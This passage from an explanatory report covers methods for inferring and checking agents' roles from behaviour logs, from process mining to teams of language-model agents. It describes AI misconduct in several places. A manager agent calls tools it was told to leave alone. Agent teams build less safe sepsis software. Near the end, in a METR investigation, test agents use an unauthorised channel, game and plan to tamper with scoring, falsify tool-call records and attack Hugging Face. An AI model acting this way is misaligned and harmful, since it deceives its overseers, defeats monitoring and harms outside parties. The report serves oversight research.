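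KARMA also infers links between agents, which TEMM left out. It treats agents that share observations or reward signals as acquainted. Synchronised actions or shared information suggest communication, and when one agent's decisions depend on another's, that suggests authority. In the paper's example graph, the agent handling hostile traffic has authority over the others during an attack. These inferences need care, because two agents may add copies at the same moment without communicating, if each has noticed the same rise in traffic. An observer could check this by hiding the rise from one agent and seeing whether it still acted at the same time as the other.

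The most significant addition is a loop in which training begins with few constraints, analysts infer roles and goals from the agents' behaviour, and these become constraints in the next round. This could reduce the need for expert knowledge, because designers don't have to know the right roles in advance. It also makes the circularity worse. If an analyst dismisses C's chopping as noise after the first round and calls it a server, a mask prevents C from chopping in the next round. Its trajectories then fit the server role, and the analyst seems to have been right, even if C's chopping had been important to the kitchen.

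The KARMA paper reports that its agents kept the cluster working better than three existing systems did. This comparison might reveal an inferred role that made the agents perform worse, but good performance doesn't show that the roles describe how the agents would behave without the constraints.

### MAMAD and automatic analysis

*Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* turns the approach into a general method called MAMAD. MAMAD treats design as a constrained optimisation problem, in which agents should maximise reward while respecting MOISE+ roles and goals. The designer models the environment, trains agents under the constraints, analyses their behaviour and transfers them to the real system. The paper reports that the resulting systems perform as expected, comply with the design requirements and are explainable. As with MOISE+MARL, masks can guarantee part of the compliance,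 so explainability is the claim that depends on whether the inferred organisation is correct.

Soulé's doctoral thesis applies the same four activities to a drone swarm, a company's computer network and a set of small interconnected services. Future research could use latent representations to support the analysis, according to *PhD Defence “On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System”* (2025), an announcement from LCIS, the laboratory where Soulé did the work. Such representations resemble the embeddings that Silva and Chernova clustered, and they might help TEMM with behaviour that is hard to divide into labelled actions.

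CybMASDE, the software platform for MAMAD, includes a behaviour-analysis tool called Auto-TEMM. The platform's introduction doesn't explain how the tool works, but the name suggests that it automates some of the choices that analysts previously made by hand. That would make results easier to reproduce and harder for analysts to steer towards the organisation they expect. It wouldn't remove the circularity, because the program would still need a criterion for choosing the settings. If it only maximised fit to the inferred specification, it would split C into two roles.

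## Comparing behaviour with the intended organisation

TEMM's fit score measures how closely a team matches an organisation inferred from its own behaviour. The kitchen's designers also need to know whether the team follows the rules they wrote for it. Conformance checking compares recorded behaviour with a written specification and finds where they differ. Most of its methods come from process mining, a field that uses computer records, such as a log of the steps in handling an insurance claim, to study how organisations work.

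### Permissions and obligations fail differently

The server may only wait and serve, and it must serve every plated dish. C keeps to the permitted actions in four of its six steps in episode 1, and in ten of twelve over both episodes. It also meets its obligation in episode 1, since B plates two dishes and C serves two. We can't check the obligation in episode 2 because that log covers only C. C serves three dishes, but B may have plated four.

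Averaging C's two results for episode 1, 4/6 and 2/2, gives 0.83. A server that never left its role but served only two of three dishes would also get 0.83, despite leaving one table without its food.

The two kinds of failure also come to light at different times. One forbidden action establishes a breach, and nothing C does later can undo it. An unmet obligation is something that never happened, and while the episode is running C might still serve the dish. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, had to allow for this difference when they built a checker for language-model agents that use software tools. Their rules use temporal logic, which can express the order of events. In this notation, the server's obligation might be

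G(plate → F serve)

where G means "at every step" and F means "now or later". The checker can test a ban before each tool call and block the call, but it leaves rules that require something to happen eventually until the run ends, because no partial record can refute them. A deadline would allow an earlier verdict. MOISE+ lets designers limit when an obligation applies, but the kitchen's designers chose "at all times".

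The formula is also weaker than the designers' rule. If B plates two dishes and C then serves one, a serving follows each plating, so the formula holds even though the other dish goes cold. To match the rule, the formula must require that for every dish d, if someone plates d, someone later serves d. AgentLTL can express this, but the log must then record which dish each action concerned, and ours doesn't.

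An agent can also satisfy an obligation because the occasion for it never arises. If B plates nothing, C meets its obligation by doing nothing. Elkoussy and Perez found a similar problem with a rule that every name, file path or number in an agent's answer must appear in its tools' output. When they told agents to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed. For the larger models, most of the increase came from refusals, which contain nothing to check.

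### Replaying and aligning a log

Conformance checking compares an event log with a process model. Each event in the log has an activity, a time and a case, and often the agent responsible. A case is one run through the process, such as one insurance claim or one kitchen episode. The model describes the sequences of activities that the rules allow. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways of comparing the log with the model.

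The simplest method turns the model into separate rules, such as "cook before plating", and counts how many of them each case breaks. Token replay steps through the log while moving markers, called tokens, through a diagram of the model. Suppose the cook's model is take, cook, plate, but B's log reads "take, plate". The token is still before "cook" when the replay reaches "plate", so the program adds the missing token to continue, and the original token is left over at the end. The match is worse when more tokens are missing or left over, relative to all the tokens used.

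Alignment, the current state of the art, finds the allowed sequence closest to the log. It pairs matching activities and adds a penalty for each unmatched one. According to *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019), an activity that appears only in the log happened when the model did not allow it, while one that appears only in the model did not happen when expected. An alignment can therefore distinguish C's forbidden actions from any dishes it failed to serve.

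Suppose the server's model for an episode with two plated dishes allows any number of waits and requires exactly two serves. The table aligns this model with C's first episode and with an episode of an imaginary server that only waits.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: log | wait | wait | serve | chop | pass | serve | | |
| C: model | wait | wait | serve | – | – | serve | | |
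| Idle server: log | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait | – | – |
| Idle server: model | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait | serve | serve |

If each unpaired activity costs 1, both alignments cost 2. Rehse and colleagues give the usual way of turning this into a score:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment / cost of the worst case)

In the worst case nothing matches, so all six logged actions count as extra and both required serves as missing, for a total of 8 mismatches. Both servers get 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, although C served every dish and the other server served none. *Business Process Variant Analysis* also gives a simpler formula, the share of columns that match. This gives C 4/6 = 0.67 and the idle server 6/8 = 0.75, so the idle server scores higher. An analyst can give an unserved dish more weight than a stray chop, but has to choose how much more, because the log has no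 information about what matters to the designers.

Two alignments can also fit a log equally well. Suppose a shop's rules require order, payment, approval, but the log records order, approval, payment. The approval may have come too early or the payment too late, and both explanations involve one extra activity and one missing one. When different agents handle approvals and payments, the choice of alignment determines which of them appears to be at fault.

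### Fitness and precision

A specification that let everyone do everything would fit any log perfectly, so process mining researchers report precision as well as fitness. Fitness is high when the specification allows what the agents did, and precision is high when it allows little else. (This fitness is separate from TEMM's organisational fit.) *OrgMining 2.0* (Yang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) defines both measures for models of who may do which work.

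Their fitness is the share of events in which the agent had permission to do what it did. For precision, let n be the number of agents with permission to do at least one of the recorded events, and k the number with permission to do a particular event. The event scores

(n − k + 1) / n

if the agent that did it had permission, and 0 if not. Precision is the average score over all events that the model allows somebody to do. These are the results for the 18 actions in the kitchen's first episode:

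| Specification | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Intended roles | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Intended roles, but C may also chop and pass | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Everyone may do everything | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Under the intended roles, C's chop and pass score 0 and the other 16 actions score 1. If C may also chop and pass, each of the six chops and passes has two permitted agents and scores 2/3, so the total is still 16 out of 18. As a description of the log alone, the second specification is better because it allows everything that happened without losing precision, but that doesn't mean the designers gave C permission to chop and pass.

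This measure of precision penalises shared work even when agents really do share it. In Yang and colleagues' example of an insurance office with six employees, a model has a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.883. They attribute the shortfall to a group in which Pete and Bob may both register two kinds of claim, though each registered only one kind. But by the paper's formula, splitting that group would raise precision only to 0.933. The rest comes from John and Sue, who may both check and decide the same claims and both did so. A specification that perfectly described a warehouse with ten interchangeable transporters would still have low precision by this measure.

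Yang and colleagues also provide measures for locating a mismatch. One gives a group's share of all the work of a given type, and another gives that type's share of the group's own work. Treated as a group of one, C did a third of the chopping in episode 1, but chopping was only a sixth of its work. A designer would use the first measure to check who handles the knives and the second to check whether tables are being neglected.

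### Mining roles and handovers

Process miners also infer organisations from logs, usually by grouping people who do similar activities or by tracing who passes work to whom. Tour, Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2022) do both in *Agent Miner*, as part of a field they call agent system mining. Their algorithm splits each case into stretches in which only one agent works. The first event of each stretch shows who took over, so these events give the handovers. In their invented medical example, one doctor examines a patient, another runs tests, a third provides therapy, and the patient then returns to the first doctor. The algorithm builds a model of the handovers and one of each type of agent, then inserts the agent models into the handover model.

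To find the types, Tour and colleagues list each agent's pairs of consecutive activities. For any two agents, they calculate the share of each agent's pairs that the other also has, and subtract the larger share from 1 to get a distance. In episode 1, A has three pairs (fetch–chop, chop–pass and pass–fetch) and C has five. They have only chop–pass in common, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Using the larger share makes short records ambiguous. An agent that had only chopped once and then passed once would be at distance 0 from both A and C.

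The researchers tested Agent Miner on nine real datasets and compared its models with those of a standard algorithm that describes the process as a whole. For one municipality's records, the smallest Agent Miner model had 122 nodes and arcs and the standard one had 199. Both had a recall (a counterpart of fitness) of 0.95 and almost the same precision. On another dataset, Agent Miner's model was larger than the standard one, at 535 nodes and arcs against 350, and less precise. These comparisons measure how well the models reproduce the logs. They can't confirm that the agent types are real, because the researchers had no independent record of the employees' roles and assumed that the data came from interacting agents.

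Agent Miner could not find the kitchen's handovers, because our log has no times and doesn't identify the dishes.

### Logs of AI agents

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied process mining to a small team of language-model agents that does arithmetic. A calculator agent has arithmetic tools, a decomposer breaks up expressions, and a manager assigns the work. The manager is instructed not to call tools itself. The researchers ran the team 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5, and mined the record of which agent called which tool. In most runs the manager called the arithmetic tools directly, which the researchers call a "breach of responsibility".

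The log showed that the manager's behaviour did not match its instructions. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools did not stop all its calls. They stopped when the researchers also made the wording of the task and the manager's background stricter.

They also wanted to know which variations the developer had intended. After a division, sometimes the calculator did the addition and sometimes the manager did. A language model searched the specification for a rule that would explain this, and found the instruction to do division before addition. That explains why addition came next but not why different agents did it, so the developer still had to decide which agent should do the addition.

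Detecting rare breaches takes many runs. If a breach occurs in 1% of runs, by the paper's formula it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Two kitchen episodes would give a 2% chance.

How an activity is defined also affects what a mined model can reveal. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) builds a workflow graph from agents' logs and automatically groups language-model calls that share a system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. This reduces configuration, but the groups follow the designer's instructions. If two agents had the same prompt and one drifted into another job, the grouping alone would not separate them.

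Elkoussy and Perez gave seven language models tasks with a prescribed procedure and scored each run's compliance by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. The tools did simple arithmetic but had uninformative names. Two of the models ranked in opposite orders on accuracy and compliance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but scored only 0.74 for compliance, largely because it called tools in the wrong order. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 for compliance but got only 43% of the answers right.

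Enforcing the rules had mixed effects. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent tried again, raised compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four models, this gave the lowest compliance of the three settings, because a stopped agent could not recover or meet its remaining obligations.

Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues (2026), in *LAMAS*, propose building such comparisons into a running system. In their architecture, each position in an organisation has its own supervising agent, which stores the position's permissions and obligations, while a separate member agent, such as a language model, does the work. The system mines the actual organisation from event logs, compares it with the target and can then change the target. The paper presents a design but no experiment, so it doesn't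 show how often the mined organisation would be accurate enough to justify changing the target.

### When the monitor misses some actions

All these checks become less certain when the log has gaps. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) work out what a monitor can infer when it observes only some of the agents' actions. Each verdict in the table concerns a single step.

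| | Monitor sees the action | Monitor sees every agent's action, and this isn't among them | Some actions unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory action | fulfilled | violated | unknown |
| Forbidden action | violated | fulfilled | unknown |

With a camera only on the serving hatch, the kitchen's designers could confirm that C had served a dish but not that it had stayed away from the chopping board. If the only camera were on the board, they could catch C chopping but couldn't tell whether it had served everything. A monitor that assumes unseen actions didn't happen will report that servers neglected their job when it can't see the hatch, and that they didn't chop when it can't see the board.

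The monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. In the paper's main example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids them to enter an occupied office. Cameras cover only some corridors. At the first step, the monitor observes robot 1 leaving office a, but not where robots 2 and 3 go. At the next step, it observes robot 3 leaving office a. Robot 3 must have entered that office unobserved at the first step, while robot 1 was still there, so robot 3 broke the norm. Robot 2 could have moved to only two offices, both occupied, so it also broke the norm, though the monitor can't determine which office it entered.

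Checking every combination of unseen actions takes too long in large buildings, so Criado and Such also developed an approximation that considers each unseen robot's possible actions separately. In simulations with up to 500 offices and cameras on 40% of the corridors, the approximation detected 52% of violations, compared with 31% for a monitor that used only direct observations. The 52% includes 12 percentage points for violations where the approximation established that a robot had broken the norm but could not identify which move broke it.

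The same reasoning could fill a gap in the kitchen log. If C's record were missing but A had passed two ingredients and B had taken three, C must have passed one, provided that B never passes ingredients and none were waiting at the start. This inference depends on knowing everything the agents can do and how each action changes the kitchen, as the monitor knows for the robots and their building. It could be wrong if a trained agent had found an unexpected way to move ingredients.

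Some records of fulfilled obligations also come from the agents being checked. In Jensen's Bomberman teams, for example, agents mark their own goals as satisfied, so a check based on those messages would rely on self-reports.

### Reading a mismatch

After a check finds C's chop and pass, someone still has to interpret them. Yang and colleagues point out that the interpretation depends on the model's purpose. A mismatch is a reason to revise the model if it is meant to describe the team, but a reason to look into the team's behaviour if the model sets out what the team should do. Even in the second case, C may have been failing at its job, helping A, or following a better division of labour than the one the designers wrote down.

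If C was failing, a plated dish may have been on the counter while C was at the chopping board. C's observations would show whether it could see the dish, and timestamps would show how long the dish sat there. Checking the obligation as written can't detect a delay, because it requires C to serve every dish but not promptly.

If C was helping, A was probably behind when C started chopping. A record of the ingredients waiting at the board would show this, and so would a request for help. Jensen's Bomberman agents use a standard protocol to ask teammates for help when they are trapped between boxes they can't blow up without killing themselves. An observer with those messages could tell a rescue from an aimless detour. Trained agents may not send such messages, and the observer then has to rely on the timing.

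In the existing log, A and C together passed three ingredients in episode 1, but B took only two and plated two dishes. A's passes alone could have supplied both dishes. C's help therefore did not increase the number of dishes, although it may have let B start the second one sooner. Labels for individual ingredients would show whether B used the one C chopped.

A better division of labour should appear as a regular pattern and produce better results. The designers could compare how quickly dishes reach the tables in episodes where C chops and episodes where it doesn't. The episodes should have similar numbers of orders, because if C helps mainly when the kitchen is busy, its help will coincide with slow service even if it speeds things up. The same question applies to Fournier and colleagues' manager. It may have been quicker for the manager to do a short sum than to delegate it, but the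 researchers looked at who called which tool, not at whether delegation improved the answers.

Faster service would still not settle whether to change the rule. The designers may have banned the server from chopping so that the agent that handles finished plates never touches raw meat, and a log of actions and delivery times would not record that reason. Perfect compliance would not justify keeping the rule either. Elkoussy and Perez warn that full compliance does not make a harmful procedure safe, and a server could score 100% by following a poor rule.

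## Roles and motives in teams of language-model agents

Suppose the kitchen's designers replace C with a language model and write "You are the server" in its prompt. The new C still leaves the hatch to chop, but first writes, "A is behind, so I'll help with the vegetables." The observer now has a written role, a record of actions and a stated reason, and has to decide how much weight to give each.

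van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. The agent's observations are the text that the harness gives the model. Its actions are mostly messages to other agents and calls to tools, such as a search engine or a file editor. Designers usually assign roles in the prompt, so the log itself often contains part of the intended specification.

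Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect what the model does next. But it may also omit a reason that affected the action or include one that didn't. C's sentence about the vegetables is therefore more behaviour to explain. It fits an agent that wants to help, but also one that chops out of habit and writes a plausible reason first.

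### Turning past behaviour into instructions

Designers who write roles by hand have to guess which division of labour will suit the task. *ExRole*, from August 2026, instead derives roles from records of earlier teamwork and gives them to the agents as instructions. Each team has three agents running the same seven-billion-parameter model. They answer questions that require facts from several documents, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The agents take turns, up to six in total. On each turn, an agent can leave a short message on a shared board, and must then either search or give the team's answer.

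The method describes every turn in the log with 30 numbers. Fourteen summarise the agent's record so far, including how often it has searched, answered or sent messages, when it tends to act, and how often it has found useful evidence. Four count its searches, answers, messages and turns. Five describe the whole team's activity, two give progress through the episode and the remaining budget, and five indicate what kind of action the agent just took.

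A neural network, the encoder, turns these numbers into an embedding. It learns to do so by predicting the same agent's next action, whether that agent will find useful evidence later, and the team's final reward, or return. Training minimises

L = action error + evidence error + 0.5 × (return error)²

The encoder receives as input only what has happened up to the current turn, and the future is used only as a prediction target. Turns that lead to similar futures therefore tend to get similar embeddings. K-means groups the embeddings, and each large enough group becomes a candidate role.

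For the MuSiQue benchmark, the researchers derived the roles from 323 turns in 64 episodes. They ran the role-finding procedure three times and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, so the roles were broadly similar across runs, but a fair number of turns were grouped differently.

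A program then matches the clusters to four role types that the researchers wrote in advance: Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier and Analyst. For example, a cluster with many early searches that found evidence scores highly as a Researcher. The program gives each cluster a different type where it can. The agents' behaviour therefore determines which type each cluster gets, but a cluster of agents that mostly repeated one another's searches would still get one of these four.

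Each agent keeps one role for the whole episode. The team then trains further by reinforcement learning, which gives extra credit to individual turns that help. One version, Shared, uses the same trainable weights for every role. The other, Routed, also adjusts how strongly different parts of those weights act, depending on the role.

### How much the roles helped

The researchers tested the teams on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

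| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Three agents, random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Three agents, induced roles shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 |
| *ExRole*, Shared | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| *ExRole*, Routed | 30.0 | 50.0 |

Hand-written roles did worse than no roles on both benchmarks, so a role prompt isn't helpful in itself. The results for shuffled roles are harder to interpret, because mismatching roles and agents gave the worst result on MuSiQue but the best of the controls on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

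Another experiment suggests that the roles explain only a small part of the improvement. The researchers trained four versions of the Shared team on MuSiQue, with and without induced roles and with and without credit for individual turns. The version with both answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, two questions more than the version with neither (29.0%). The version with only roles scored 29.5%, and the version with only turn credit scored 26.5%. The version with neither also scored nine points higher than the no-role team in the table, so much of the gap in the table probably comes from differences in training. Each version was trained only once, so differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

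The advantage disappeared on a third benchmark, HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia. The two versions with induced roles scored 30.0% and 30.5%, compared with 33.5% for a team without roles and 34.5% for one with random role prompts.

### Separating a role from the agent that plays it

If the Researcher is always agent 1 and always speaks first, an observer can't tell whether its behaviour comes from the role, the agent or the position. The experiment therefore ran both versions with all nine combinations of three speaking orders and three ways of assigning roles to agents. This gave 3,600 episodes, with no further training.

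They then tried to predict each action. Adding the role to a predictor that already used the agent's identity and the stage of the episode reduced its error by about 19%. The Researcher searched on 96.6% of its turns, the Analyst on 85.8% and the Verifier on 61.3%. The researchers also measured the distance between action frequencies, where 0 means identical. In the Shared version, the average distance was 0.004 between different agents playing the same role and 0.268 between different roles.

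Different agents can take on these roles, as the definition requires. However, the agents share one network and can read their roles in their prompts, so any of them should behave like a Verifier when given the Verifier's instructions. The experiment shows that the instructions changed the agents' behaviour, but it can't show that the earlier teams, whose logs supplied the clusters, already had a verifier.

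Teams did best when the Verifier spoke first, followed by the Researcher and then the Analyst. Speaking first is odd for an agent that is supposed to check the others' work, so "Verifier" may be a poor description of what the role contributed.

### Roles that nobody assigned

The April 2026 experiment in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* gave each agent only a name and a list of the others in a group chat. In the main version, seven different language models discussed a project such as a food-delivery app with a budget of €50,000. Two other models labelled each message for five kinds of behaviour, including leading, agreeing, making small talk and giving technical detail, and a label counted only if both assigned it. A person also labelled 609 messages and agreed fairly well with one of the two labelling models (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

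The labels give each agent a behavioural profile. The table shows the average similarity between the profiles of agents in the same group, where 1 means the same mix of behaviours.

| Group | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models | 0.56 |
| Different models, no list of the other agents | 0.56 |
| Different models, no name for the agent itself | 0.68 |
| Different models, real model names shown | 0.77 |
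| Copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty system prompt | 0.89 |

Copies of one model behaved much more alike than different models did, so existing differences between the models probably explain much of the variation. But those differences showed less when the agents knew one another's real model names or had no system prompt, so the context also mattered.

The paper attributes the profiles to interaction because they almost vanished when each agent worked alone. Only 4.2% of messages then had any of the five labels, compared with 64.3% in groups. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. Technical detail is a fairer test, because an agent could provide it alone. It fell from 39% of messages in groups to 4% when agents worked alone. A more direct test would put the same model into groups with different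 members and see whether it took on a different role.

Different profiles also don't establish a division of labour. One agent may agree often and another may give a lot of technical detail while both do the same job. Agents taking over a missing agent's work would be better evidence. The experiment included an eighth model that always returned an error message. In 21 runs of the main version, the other agents responded to its absence 13 times. They only noted the absence in eight of these responses, took over its work in two and reassigned it in three. Without the human check, the count would have been too high, because the labelling models had mislabelled messages addressed to everyone as responses to the missing agent.

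### What agents infer about one another

The agents can also draw conclusions about their partners by observing them. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues have agents rate their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits, with brief evidence for each rating. Four traits concern warmth (sharing the task's goals, collaboration, trustworthiness and malice) and four concern competence (ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency). The ratings go into the agent's prompt and can influence its next decision.

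The distinction affects how to fix a failure. If a dish doesn't reach its table, C may have been unwilling to serve it, which calls for a different incentive, or may have tried and dropped it, which calls for a different server.

To check the ratings, the researchers paired a small model, Qwen3-8B, with scripted partners in 50-round games of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A partner's warmth was its probability of choosing to cooperate, and its competence was the probability that its choice succeeded. The agent saw both the choice and the payoff, so it could distinguish an unwilling partner from an incompetent one, whereas many real logs record only the outcome.

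The comparison agent also reasoned about past rounds but didn't rate its partner's traits. Explicit ratings raised the F1 score for recognising a cooperative partner from 0.52 to 0.81 in the stag hunt and from 0.43 to 0.73 in the prisoner's dilemma. They also improved play, reducing the shortfall from the best possible payoff in the stag hunt from 65% to 15%.

The ratings distinguished partners less clearly when the partners had a reason to deceive. In Werewolf, a hidden-role game like Avalon, agents rated ordinary villagers only 0.75 points more trustworthy than werewolves on the seven-point scale. Players rated more malicious were more likely to be voted out later, which suggests that agents acted on the ratings, whether or not the ratings were correct.

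The quality of the ratings also depended on which model produced them. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everyone favourably, while Qwen3-8B used more of the scale. When GPT-4o-mini agents played Werewolf with their own ratings, their task score rose from 25.3 to 29.5, but the change was not significant. With ratings from Qwen3-8B, it rose to 36.5. An analyst who uses a language model to read logs could have the same problem, because a model that rates everyone favourably will rarely identify a saboteur.

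### When everyone keeps to their role

*Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy that sorts the failures of language-model teams into 14 types under three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the result. One type, disobeying a role specification, accounted for only about 1.5% of the recorded failures. This is a share of failures rather than of runs, and it depends on the system. The manager that Fournier and colleagues studied, for example, overstepped its role in most runs.

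Agents can also do harm by sticking too closely to their roles. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

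The safety and cost targets could not both be met. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient, which was above the cost target. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

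Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

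The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. The model also looked for agents that said someone else should fix the problem, or argued that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript. The model had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings despite instructions not to reason backwards from the result.

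They then compared several team designs. The first column of figures in the table shows how much each design improved the safety score over the basic team, in percentage points and averaged over five models. The second shows the improvement that remained after a regression accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Design | Sepsis, improvement | Sepsis, remaining | News, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
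| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The manager made one of the programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this was enough to raise the average to the single agent's level, and most of the improvement was associated with more testing and fixing. The safety document, in which the manager set out requirements for the whole system, seems to have worked differently, perhaps by making each programmer more cautious.

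This evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the team designs but not the behaviours, so something else may have led some teams both to test more and to choose safer programs. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and a safety lead on its own made little difference. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy across both tasks. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help.

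Conformance checking could miss the problem. If each programmer finished its own part and left the rest alone, every agent did what its role required, and no role included checking the whole program. An observer could also wrongly infer from the team's program that the agents value low costs above patients' lives. The same model made a different choice when it worked alone, so the apparent preference comes at least partly from how the work was divided.

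### Inferring the motive for an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were doing and why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

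About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had intended the agents to have no organisation, so every role on the board departed from the intended specification. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. It appointed others as recruiters, who looked for agents willing to take part in risky experiments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

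An early report by the news site The Decoder said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Both motives could lead to the same actions, because records of other agents' attempts might contain solutions as well as clues about the scoring. An observer therefore can't tell from the attack alone which motive the agents had, just as an observer couldn't tell from C's walk to the chopping board whether it wanted to help or expected to find a dish there.

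The agents' behaviour before the attack is more informative. Within hours of starting the board, they worked out how to generate the correct flags without completing the tasks. If they had wanted only the flags, they could have stopped there. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most of the activity on the board concerned ways to deceive or tamper with this supposed check.

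An agent with that belief might still have wanted to steal a complete solution, because it would show a legitimate route to the flag. But METR points out that many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They had good reason to be, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Stolen solutions could still have helped agents with solvable tasks, so the motive may have varied between agents.

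The agents were also wrong about the scoring. OpenAI had not set up any check of their transcripts, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags. An observer who assumed that they knew this would find the attack pointless. The attack makes sense only when explained by a goal combined with a false belief, like the student's detour in search of the Mexican food truck.

The participants may have had different reasons for joining. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, which would have let the agents substitute easier ones. Others joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone and were inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training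 had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases.

Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. This is weaker evidence that they cared about the group than it appears, because recruiters often approached agents that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Such an agent would have given up almost nothing by helping, so its decision shows that it had some reason to help, but not that it would have sacrificed a good score.

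METR based its account mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them, so they could compare an agent's private reasoning with what it told the others. They estimated from a sample of 100 messages that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

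The agents often wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. They developed ways to falsify the record of their tool calls but made little effort to disguise their chains of thought. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose of the falsification was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This openness makes the stated motives more credible, although an agent that admits to one motive may still have others. Agents that recognise a test may also write differently from agents that don't.

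About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The ones the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

METR calls its answers preliminary and says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scorer. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, as there were over a thousand and they were very long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

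The other attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The investigators had no access to it, so they couldn't test whether it would still take an interest in Hugging Face if given the same tasks with an accurate description of the scoring.

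## Testing whether an inferred role or goal is correct

METR's investigators would have learned more from an experiment on the model that attacked Hugging Face than from further transcripts, because the rival explanations predict different results for it. Observers can also test an inferred role or goal in easier ways, but these tests rule out fewer wrong answers.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

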